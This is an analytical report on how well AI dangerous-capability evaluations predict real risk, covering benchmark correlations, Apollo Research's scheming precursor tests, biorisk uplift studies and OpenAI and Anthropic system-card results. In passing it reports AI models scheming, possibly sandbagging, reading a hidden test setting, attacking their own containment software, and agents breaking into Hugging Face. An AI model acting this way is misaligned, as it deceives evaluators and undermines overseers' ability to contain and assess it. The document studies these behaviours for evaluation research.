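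Models from different developers also behaved very differently despite similar knowledge scores. For safe behaviour, o3-mini scored 0.99 out of 1, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. More knowledgeable models tended to behave better among eight from OpenAI (a correlation of +0.59) but worse among five from Qwen (−0.90). These groups are too small to prove much, but they suggest that behaviour depends heavily on a developer's training choices, which an academic quiz doesn't measure.

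The audit also tested whether models that recognise danger avoid it. R-Judge shows a model records of other agents' actions and asks whether they were unsafe. AgentHarm gives the model tools and harmful tasks, then scores how much of each task it completes. Across 18 models, the correlation between doing well on R-Judge and behaving safely on AgentHarm ranged from −0.29 to +0.02, depending on how the researchers scored R-Judge. Using one of those scoring methods, they had earlier found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. The same method gave +0.02 across all 18, and a quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Claims about knowledge and safety that rest on a handful of models therefore deserve distrust.

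Both benchmarks have faults that could blur a real relationship. R-Judge's official score combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how many of its warnings are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

$$\frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} \approx 0.69$$

which beats five of the 21 models with valid results. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. The safest score in the group belonged to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable models.

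### Predicting agent scores from a hundred questions

Song and colleagues tried to predict models' scores on agent benchmarks as cheaply as possible. They took 14 models whose scores on four such benchmarks were known and collected the models' answers to questions from 19 cheaper tests. They then used their method, PACE, to choose 100 of these questions for each agent benchmark.

PACE chooses some questions only because models that answer them correctly tend to do well on the agent benchmark. When choosing the rest, it also favours questions that contribute a lot to the overall pattern of differences between models. It then weights the questions so that the weighted answers match the known agent scores as closely as possible.

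With far more questions than models, it is easy to find a combination that fits by luck. A standard method that chose and weighted the questions in a single step matched the known scores to within about half a point, then missed new models by 5.7 points on average. Song and colleagues therefore left out one model at a time, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the score of the one they had left out. PACE's results were:

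| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions using the web) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (fixing software, with images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

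This costs less than 1% as much as running the agent benchmarks. Ordering 84% of pairs correctly is very useful to a developer deciding which of several versions of a model to test fully.

The smallest average error and the worst ranking both occurred on SWE-bench Verified. The models' scores there were probably close together, so a forecast could be only two points off and still put two models in the wrong order. An evaluator would have the same difficulty judging whether a model near a threshold has crossed it.

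PACE selected 100 questions to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Although that test involves no images, 63 of the questions came from visual puzzles and a test of reading web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the leading models well, whereas most of the models could already answer the coding questions. The questions therefore predict a model's coding score without measuring its coding skill, and the prediction would fail if a developer trained a model to program but not to solve visual puzzles.

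Factual knowledge seems to have contributed little to PACE's predictions, at least for SWT-Bench, where 95 of the 100 questions came from planning problems, visual puzzles and web pages. PACE is therefore better evidence that cheap tests can predict success than that knowledge tests can.

Predicting a left-out model is also easier than predicting the next generation of models. Ten of the 14 models came in closely related pairs, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so PACE usually had data from a close relative of the model it was predicting. All four agent benchmarks used the same scaffold. The researchers give no error bars for their main results, and they warn that errors may grow for a model with a new design or training method, and that a developer who knew the questions could train on them. PACE also can't predict an ability that none of the cheap tests measures.

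None of the four agent benchmarks tests a dangerous capability. Evaluators who wanted a cheap stand-in for cyberattack tests would first have to run the expensive tests on a varied group of models, then rerun them as models changed.

### An early warning that came late

In May 2024, Apollo Research built precursor evaluations to forecast scheming, in which a model deceives or works against its developers or users to pursue a conflicting goal. Seven months later, it published tests of scheming itself. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of tests on 22 models, with 100 runs of each test per model.

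Some of the precursors tested whether a model could reason about itself. In one, the model had to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambled that word in everything the model wrote. The model had to notice the problem and remove the word from the filter's list. Other precursors tested theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. For example, a model had to order supplies for a gender-reveal party without letting the parent learn the baby's sex beforehand. Each task had easy, medium and hard versions, and the easier ones came with more hints.

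Precursor tests work as an early warning if no model schemes before it passes their threshold. Apollo Research wanted to be able to say, for instance, that no model with an average below 0.3 on the precursors scored above 0.1 on scheming. Any model that did would be a missed warning. A model that passed the precursor threshold but not the scheming one would be a false alarm, which matters less.

The researchers tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high (0.85, for example) that there was almost nothing to miss. When the precursor threshold was at or above the scheming threshold, many pairs produced misses, at rates the researchers judged unacceptable for high-risk decisions. Precursor scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores.

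The easy precursors were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Many hard versions depended on a single unusual insight. Without a hint, even a very capable model rarely checks whether something is altering its output, so it scores zero on the filter task. That zero would reassure someone using the task as a warning, even though the model might do well on a scheming test that didn't require this insight. A harder precursor therefore doesn't necessarily give a more cautious warning.

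The study provides limited evidence about knowledge tests because its precursors were themselves agent tasks, in which the model used tools to reach a goal. It shows that one set of goal-achievement tests failed to predict another. Questions about self-reasoning might have predicted worse, but Apollo Research didn't try them.

Second, the scheming tests mixed capability with propensity. A model that could scheme but did not would get a low score, and no test of ability alone could have predicted that. Correlations with a general intelligence index support this explanation. The correlation was 0.816 for precursor scores but only 0.412 for scheming scores, which was not statistically significant. As in Wang and colleagues' audit, general ability was a better predictor of what models could do than of how they behaved.

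Apollo Research recommends testing the ability in question directly wherever possible. It also hopes other evaluators will check their old forecasts in the same way. They would only need to keep their tests and run them on newer models.

### Correlates of uplift

In biology, directly measuring how much a model helps people do laboratory work requires a large trial with people in a laboratory. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes running a few such trials and using them to calibrate cheaper tests. The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses, called correlates of protection, to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people. Similarly, "correlates of uplift" would be test scores that predict how much a model would help people in a laboratory.

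SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and that an adequate uplift study costs millions. LAB-Bench, however, cost more to build than Active Site's trial cost to run. Even so, evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new model, including before release.

Calibration would require detailed records of what participants asked, what the models answered and where each attempt failed. Researchers could then check whether a benchmark detects the same mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues did part of this when they traced failures in Active Site's trial to bad advice that newer models no longer give. One reader of SecureBio's post noted that such an inference needs many assumptions. It assumes that the model's answer caused the failure, that a newer model would answer that participant's question better, and that the better answer would have changed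 the outcome.

Researchers would also need trials that compare several models. SecureBio wants to know whether differences in uplift between models match the differences in their benchmark scores. A trial that gives everyone the same choice of models can't show this, because it yields only one estimate of uplift. If 20% of novices finished a task with one model and 30% with a better one, a trial would need about 290 people for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Active Site's trial had 153 people in total. Counting how many steps each person completes, instead of only whether they finish, would reduce the number needed, but probably not enough to make such trials routine.

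Any calibration could also go out of date. SecureBio warns that once a score affects decisions, developers have reasons to change the score without changing the underlying ability. It also warns that real-world usefulness may jump once a model passes some unknown threshold, as happened with coding agents. A line fitted to models below that threshold would underestimate the usefulness of models above it. Looking for correlates of uplift is a reasonable research plan for now, but nobody has yet established one.

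### Predicting a test and predicting harm

None of the studies cited here predicts harm itself. Zhu, Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Song and colleagues, and Apollo Research all used tests to predict results on other tests. Wang and colleagues studied blackmail and leaking only in fictional scenarios, and they state that none of their outcome measures estimates harm in deployment. Correlates of uplift would predict the results of laboratory trials, which are closer to harm but still leave out secrecy, materials and intent.

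Nor can evaluators simply link the predictions together. Suppose a quiz has a correlation of $r_{qt}$ with a trial, and the trial has a correlation of $r_{th}$ with harm. The correlation between the quiz and harm can then lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{qt}\,r_{th} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{qt}^2)(1-r_{th}^2)}$$

If the two known correlations are 0.8 and 0.6, the correlation between the quiz and harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. The quiz could predict harm very well or not at all, even though both known correlations look strong.

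Evaluations have come closest to forecasting real damage in computer security. After the Hugging Face break-in, Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch's index of attack benchmarks. Irregular had also found Sol combining several flaws in complex ways to gain increasing access, as the agents did in the real attack. This is one incident, and most of the agents ran a different, unreleased model, but the relevant tests measured success at attacks. They showed that such an attack was possible, but not that the agents would choose to carry it out.

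## What do current evaluation suites measure?

Developers publish the results of dangerous-capability evaluations in system cards, documents released with each new model. In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted the tests for biological risk in the latest cards from eight AI companies. Benchmarks, by which they meant closed-ended questions that a program can grade, made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

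Some of these percentages are based on very few tests. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, so its 40% represents about four of them. OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models, so its 50% presumably represents two. Ho and Berg knew of nothing that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published about whether they ran such tests.

### A count for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, describes its tests in enough detail to classify them. The table below sorts them by what earns the points:

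- In a knowledge test, the model states a fact or explains something.
- In a prediction or troubleshooting test, it says how an experiment will turn out or why one went wrong.
- In a software task, it acts on a computer and someone checks the result. This includes simulated tasks and attacks on copies of real programs.
- The last column is for studies in which people use the model or somebody does physical work.

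A set with both knowledge and troubleshooting questions counts as troubleshooting. The table leaves out refusal tests and reviews that produce only an expert's opinion. It includes two biology tests that OpenAI was about to retire.

| Field and tester | Knowledge | Prediction or troubleshooting | Software task | People or physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Biology, SecureBio | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
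| Computer security, OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Computer security, Irregular | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| AI research, OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 11 | 20 | 0 |

A few of these placements are debatable. SecureBio calls all four of its question sets knowledge benchmarks, but two are versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of troubleshooting questions. OpenAI's eight security tests could also be split differently, since two are long attacks that its own experts supervised. No reasonable change would alter the main pattern that OpenAI tests biology mostly with questions and the other two fields with tasks.

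The reasons are probably practical. A model can break into a copy of a browser without hurting anyone, and a program can confirm that it got in, but nobody wants a model to show that it can make a dangerous virus. OpenAI also cites earlier laboratory uplift studies as evidence, but it did not report a new one for this model.

OpenAI now relies less on benchmarks, by Ho and Berg's definition. Of its eight biology tests that are not due for retirement, only two (25%) use closed-ended questions. But the other six use predictions and open-ended troubleshooting questions, so the change has not brought OpenAI's own biology tests much closer to measuring success at goals.

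OpenAI used a similar set of tests for its life-sciences model almost two months later. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology tests. Judging by their names, one covers knowledge, three cover troubleshooting and four cover prediction.

### Explaining why an experiment failed

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels called High and Critical. It gives most tests an indicative threshold, a score it treats as a sign that a model has reached a level. For biology, the High level concerns a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and OpenAI assesses it with four troubleshooting tests.

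| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds match the score an expert at about the 80th percentile would get. The 80% threshold for tacit knowledge is the score someone would get by always giving the experts' most common answer.

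ProtocolQA uses well-known published procedures with glaring errors added. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online, then added subtler errors. Astra failed ProtocolQA with 41% but passed TroubleshootingBench with 48%, even though the second test sounds harder. The threshold for TroubleshootingBench was 18 points lower because experts did much worse on it. Passing a threshold based on expert scores can therefore reflect how badly the experts did as much as how much the model knows.

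Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal earns no points. OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts refusals as correct, which gives an upper bound. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63.3%), and its adjusted score of 90% implies that it refused another 16. It got 86% of the 44 questions it answered right. Both the 86% and the adjusted 90% pass the 80% threshold, and Astra fails only if refusals count as wrong answers.

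SecureBio leaves refusals out of the calculation. That method would give a score of about 60% on OpenAI's virology figures. SecureBio reported 57.8% for a pre-release version of the model. The choice of method can move a score by seven points, so anyone comparing virology scores from different documents needs to check which method each tester used.

Three of the four adjusted scores were above their thresholds, so OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat Astra as High. It said further laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion. It is considering retiring the last two tests in the table because they may be close to saturation.

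### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if an expert could use it to develop a dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI thinks designing a new pathogen is one of the main bottlenecks. It tests a safer stand-in for that skill by having models predict the results of real experiments, three of which use unpublished data.

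| What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | Best Astra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus's shell package | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| How single changes affect a human protein, SHP2 | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells through different mammals' receptors | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
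| Which mutations will appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve | Penalty (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Some of the best scores come from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse. Astra missed every threshold.

The penalty in the last row needs some explanation. For each possible mutation, the model gives a probability $q$ that it will be the one to appear. When a mutation does appear, the model's penalty is

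$$-\ln q$$

so it pays little if it expected the mutation and a lot if it had nearly ruled it out. If OpenAI averages this penalty over all observed mutations, as is usual, the threshold of 9.40 means giving a typical mutation that did occur a chance of about 1 in 12,000. Astra's 12.58 means a chance of about 1 in 290,000. To reach the threshold, it would have to make the right mutations about 24 times as probable.

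OpenAI admits setting these thresholds is difficult. It set those for the three newest tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a simple statistical forecast for the evolution test. A model that scored 0.61 on the protein test would not be meaningfully more dangerous than one that scored 0.59.

These tests also measure skill at data analysis. In the virus-shell test, the model gets 5,000 variants with known results, a numerical summary of each sequence and a computer to run programs on, and has to predict the results for 1,100 more variants. A good data analyst could do fairly well without knowing what a virus is. In the SHP2 test, the model likewise sees the results for about half of the mutations.

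A misuser with the same data could fit the same patterns, so the skill is still relevant. But someone designing a truly new pathogen would probably not have several thousand earlier results to learn from. OpenAI argues that a low score on its protein test suggests limited Critical capability, because the test is much more constrained than open-ended design. That seems reasonable, but the same constraints would make a high score hard to interpret.

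An older prediction test, which OpenAI has since retired, had a more basic fault. The model had to pick which of five similar proteins would bind to a target, but wasn't told that exactly one would. Some versions of the model found this out from a setting on the test computer whose name included "single_true". Astra scored 0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Naming one protein at random each time would score about 20%, so Astra's zero probably reflects how many proteins it named more than its knowledge of biochemistry.

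### Bio-Probe

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has separate headings for tests of the High level, tests of the Critical level, and additional "informational" assessments. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the card's descriptions of three new biology tests. OpenAI calls all three exploratory, so it presumably did not use them to decide which level the model reached.

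The first, Bio-Probe, comes close to a pure test of a world model. OpenAI collected 21 results, not yet public, from experiments that seven academics ran in 2025 or 2026. The model receives a description of an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis.

This design avoids several problems with other tests. The results are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised them. According to OpenAI, the model gets the context of one experiment and no large table of similar results, so it has to rely much more on what it knows about biology. It also has to predict the effect of an intervention, which requires the kind of knowledge that Richens and colleagues proved a broadly capable agent must have.

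The main weakness is the small number of results. If each of the 21 gives one yes-or-no answer, coin flips would get 14 or more right about 9% of the time. A model would have to get at least 15 right to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level, and telling two good models apart would take far more experiments. Scientists also tend to test hypotheses they expect to be true. If 15 of the 21 held up, a model that always answered "supported" would get 15 right. Scoring the model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers would help with this, but only if OpenAI compared the model with a baseline that gives the same estimate every time.

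OpenAI says it wants to find out whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test. Forecasting the result of one experiment is only part of that decision. In Gamow Labs' LabBench, leading agents interpreted earlier results well but often chose the wrong next experiment.

### A new method and a simulated laboratory

EUREKA-Bench, also in the GPT-6.2 card, requires a model to develop and program a new method for a prediction problem in biology, such as working out what an enzyme does or how a virus will interact with the bacteria it infects. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts results the model has not seen, and separately grades how novel the approach is.

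This is a goal-achievement test in which the goal is a better source of predictions. It scores both accuracy and novelty because a model could do well on accuracy alone by copying a standard method, or on novelty alone by inventing something strange that doesn't work. OpenAI is interested in the combination because scientific creativity might lead to threats that evaluators have not thought of. Accuracy on unseen results is easy to check, but judging novelty requires knowing what others have already tried, so the novelty score is probably less reliable.

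The research company Sequitur built the third test, which comes closest to laboratory work. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings. This would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without human guidance once the run started.

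It therefore covers some of what Bio-Probe and the troubleshooting questions leave out, such as keeping track of a long project. But it assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it doesn't test whether anyone could get access to one. It also can't show whether real cells would behave as the simulation does. OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for it.

One of OpenAI's retired biology tests gave models the simulated goal of designing DNA sequences to which certain proteins would bind strongly. A prediction program called BPNet scored the designs, and nobody made the DNA. OpenAI worried that a model could improve its score by copying BPNet's mistakes, without its designs binding any better in reality. It now prefers to test models on predictions that it can check against laboratory measurements, although this requires less of the models.

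OpenAI also ran a small exercise to test the model's ability to come up with creative ideas about threats. Two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts like those of a non-specialist looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Two experts using deliberately minimal prompts can't establish how the model would do for someone who pushed it harder, but questions with fixed answers could not have tested its ability to generate ideas at all.

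### Breaking into software

OpenAI's security tests for GPT-6 Astra all require the model to act. OpenAI had retired its older capture-the-flag exercises and another benchmark because they were saturated, and replaced them with six automated tests and attacks that its own experts supervised.

These tests still depend on knowledge, sometimes in ways their designers didn't want. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test based on known flaws in the Chrome browser. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, but it recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI believes that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the result, so it built a second version using only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously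 unknown flaws.

The way a test awards points also changes what it measures. ExploitBench gives partial credit by dividing an attack into 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to full control, and scoring the share that a model demonstrates over five attempts. ExploitGym gives no credit unless the model retrieves the hidden string and another AI model confirms that it used the intended flaw. A model that always got halfway would therefore get a moderate score on ExploitBench but zero on ExploitGym.

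SRE-Bench, which OpenAI added for this card, comes closest of its security tests to measuring understanding. The model gets finished programs without their source code and has to work out how they function. The benchmark has 262 of these, made from 19 privately written programs, and a model must meet six separate objectives to solve each one. With four attempts at each, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol, one generation earlier, solved 68.7%, so the test will probably not be informative for long.

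Sandbox Bench is an internal test in which models attack the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain its own agents. Astra broke through 10 of the 22 targets and Sol through one. This software is only the innermost of several layers of protection, but the attack on Hugging Face shows why OpenAI wants this measurement.

### Doing AI research

For AI research, OpenAI uses five tasks taken from work that its staff or other researchers do. In the most realistic one, the model has to find real bugs in OpenAI's experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of 41 bugs and below the indicative threshold for High.

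Another task gives the model one graphics processor and asks it to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{t_{\text{original}} - t_{\text{new}}}{t_{\text{original}}}$$

No improvement scores 0%, and halving the training time scores 50%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it needs about 28% of the original time. This scale makes late progress look small, because going from 75% to 87.5% halves the training time, just as going from 50% to 75% does.

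OpenAI accepts that success here would not show that a model could plan and run the training of a frontier model. The remaining tasks share this limit to some degree. They are writing fast code for OpenAI's hardware, improving a small open model within five hours, and competing in 72 machine-learning contests. Each has a measurable result that someone defined in advance, whereas researchers also have to choose which problem to work on. METR found that models did worse on hard-to-score tasks like that.

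### The words that trigger safeguards

OpenAI's biology tests only indirectly measure its High level, which is defined by how much a model helps a novice. The tests compare the model's answers with an expert's. The Active Site trial showed that a model can do well on such questions while the novices who use it mostly fail. For the Critical level, OpenAI lists five bottlenecks: creative ideas, new designs, help with laboratory work, help with operations, and laboratory automation. The four prediction tests cover only new designs. EUREKA-Bench and the exercise with two experts start to cover creative ideas, and Sequitur's simulation starts to cover automation.

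In computer security, the tests are much closer to the wording of the capability levels. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks from them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

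OpenAI tested the first condition almost literally. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in. They could step in for safety and to check results, but could not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

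Even this evidence doesn't fully match the wording. A browser and an operating system are hardly "many" systems. In Irregular's tests for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had to combine these results with its other tests and its own judgement. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* only that it could not rule out Critical capability, but in the September card it said that the model meets the threshold.

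The November card goes further, with GPT-6.2 Astra reaching Critical in security and High in biology, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards closely, found that its biology scores had hardly changed, falling slightly on the High-level tests and rising slightly on the Critical-level ones. He worried that the model might be deliberately underperforming.

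Anthropic divides chemical and biological danger into levels CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could substitute for the expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty.

Both descriptions concern what a person or group could achieve with the model. An uplift study could test CB-1 fairly directly, using a harmless stand-in. CB-2 is much harder to test because few people have the relevant talent and their projects take years. Its wording also leaves much room for interpretation. Anthropic thought the earlier Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2 and called the judgement much less clear than for previous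 models.

Anthropic compares a model's ability to do AI research with that of its own engineers and with the trend across earlier models. It found that Mythos 5 was well below the engineers and on the expected trend. Matching the engineers is a high standard, and no single benchmark could show whether a model meets it.

*Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains that Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, which the company publishes in regular reports. No single test now has to match the wording of a threshold, but outsiders will find it harder to tell which result would have changed the decision.

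### Outside testers and the European code

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside biology suite used to test OpenAI's November model. The suite includes five question sets, two tasks for agents, a test of refusals, and questioning by SecureBio's own virologists. One agent task requires the model to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them. The other tests whether it can get past the checks that companies run on DNA orders.

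The results were mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on two other question sets. Without its safeguards, it rebuilt published tools with 77.9% to 106.6% of the originals' performance, matching or beating some of them. On the DNA task, it scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

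SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of the model, running without the separate programs that block dangerous biology requests, refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA task. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. Knowledge tests and goal-achievement tests alone would have missed the problem, because both measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

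Other outside testers mostly use tasks. METR measures how long a software task a model can complete, and its results for Mythos 5 were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion about AI research. The UK AI Security Institute runs simulated attacks on networks and tests how models behave when nobody appears to be watching. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, used both question sets and software tasks to evaluate DeepSeek's models in 2025. Ho and Berg suggest that such bodies may deserve more trust than developers, who have a reason to test too little or understate their findings.

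The EU's code of practice accepts tests of both knowledge and success. Developers who sign it commit to running state-of-the-art evaluations with methods that suit each risk, such as question sets, task-based tests, simulations and uplift studies. The code is stricter about how hard developers try to elicit a model's capabilities, which has to match what likely misusers could manage. A developer therefore seems free to test biology mostly with questions and security mostly with tasks, as long as it can defend that choice to the European Commission.

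### What the developers keep private

In 2025, Ho and Berg found that most evaluations other than public benchmarks were described in too little detail for them to tell what the scores meant. Their main example is Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The warning level was five times the 25% scored by people with only the internet. That would be 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%, and Anthropic had not said whether it does or published the grading rules. Withholding the rules may protect dangerous details, but disclosing the maximum score seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

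OpenAI's 2026 card is better in this respect. For the four biology troubleshooting tests, it gives the number of questions, the source of the threshold and how human experts performed. For the prediction tests, it explains how OpenAI chose the thresholds but gives no expert scores. The information OpenAI withholds is mostly more directly related to the danger. The card does not name the browser or the operating system that Astra broke into, because people may still be running unpatched versions. OpenAI also keeps private the three detailed biological attack scenarios it uses to test its safeguards, though it showed them to selected outside reviewers.

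Without those scenarios, outsiders can't check whether the tests cover the steps that OpenAI considers most important. For instance, they can't tell whether an attacker could skip the step covered by the one troubleshooting test that Astra failed.

Comparing models from different companies remains difficult because many developers run their private tests only on their own models. Ho and Berg pointed out that nobody knew how o4-mini, which was about as capable as Claude Opus 4, would have done in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial. SecureBio's suite helps because it tests models from several companies on the same questions, but the group gets only brief access to them. SecureBio had 18 days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, which is far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. OpenAI released the model four days after the report.

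## Which kind of result should decide whether safeguards are needed?

Developers usually have to choose a model's safeguards within weeks, long before anyone could finish a laboratory trial. Critics and defenders of the quicker tests mostly agree that a poor score is some reassurance that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but that a good score doesn't settle whether it has one.

Anthropic built this asymmetry into its procedures. It calls a test a rule-out evaluation if a poor result would show that a model is below a danger threshold, and a rule-in evaluation if a good result would show that the model has crossed it. Most of its 2025 tests for Claude Opus 4 were rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run and typically involve trials with people.

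Passing a very hard test can show that a model is dangerous, but failing one does almost nothing to rule out danger. Duvenaud (2024) points out in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* that a model that guessed his password just by looking at him would be frightening, but a model that couldn't might still be dangerous.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Almost all the dangerous models know the relevant subject, so 99% of them pass a knowledge test, but 60% of the safe models pass it too. A goal-achievement test is harder, so only 70% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones pass it.

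One dangerous model and 360 safe ones fail the knowledge test, so a model that fails has a 0.3% chance of being dangerous. In general, if $d$ is the share of models that are dangerous, and $a$ and $b$ are the pass rates of dangerous and safe models,

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{d(1-a)}{d(1-a) + (1-d)(1-b)}$$

Replacing $1-a$ with $a$ and $1-b$ with $b$ gives the risk after a pass.

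| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Risk after a failure | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 99% | 60% | 0.3% | 15% |
| Goal achievement | 70% | 5% | 3.4% | 61% |
| Knowledge, with sandbagging or weak elicitation | 80% | 60% | 5.3% | 13% |

Before any test, each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A model that fails the knowledge test has almost no chance of being dangerous, but passing raises the probability only to about 15%. The probability is about 60% for a model that passes the goal-achievement test and still about 3% for one that fails it.

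A failed knowledge test is much less reassuring if dangerous models often fail it. In the last row, one dangerous model in five does, because it underperforms deliberately or the testers don't try hard enough, and the risk after a failure is 19 times as high. Switching to the goal-achievement test wouldn't necessarily help, since a model that deliberately underperformed on one test would probably do the same on the other.

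The knowledge test also becomes less useful as safe models improve. If 95% of the safe models passed, 954 of the 1,000 models would pass, and a pass would leave the risk at 10.4%, almost where it started.

A developer could give every model the cheap knowledge test and give the expensive goal-achievement test only to those that pass. That would mean 361 fewer models to put through the expensive test. But a model that passed the first test and failed the second would still have a 5.5% chance of being dangerous, about half the original risk, assuming the two results are independent among dangerous models and among safe ones.

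### When a poor score isn't reassuring

A quiz without internet access measures what a model remembers, but an agent doing a real job can look things up. The OpenAI models that broke through UK AISI's hardened network learned much of what they needed during the attack. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by giving Opus 4 search and research tools for its knowledge tests, though it ran LAB-Bench without them.

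An agent may also pick up a missing skill while it works. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that barely fails at every component of a dangerous task could still learn enough from the task material to complete the whole task. Near misses on the components are therefore much less reassuring than clear failures.

How reassuring a failure is also depends on the threshold for passing. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 questions about biological weapons and set the threshold at matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them, or at least 27. The model did better than the experts on 17, which Anthropic described as well below the threshold. But a novice could presumably learn a great deal from a model that beats experts on half of such questions. A failure is reassuring only if nearly every dangerous model would pass, and a threshold of 27 out of 33 is probably too high for that. Anthropic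 also considered the scores unreliable because they depended on human graders.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

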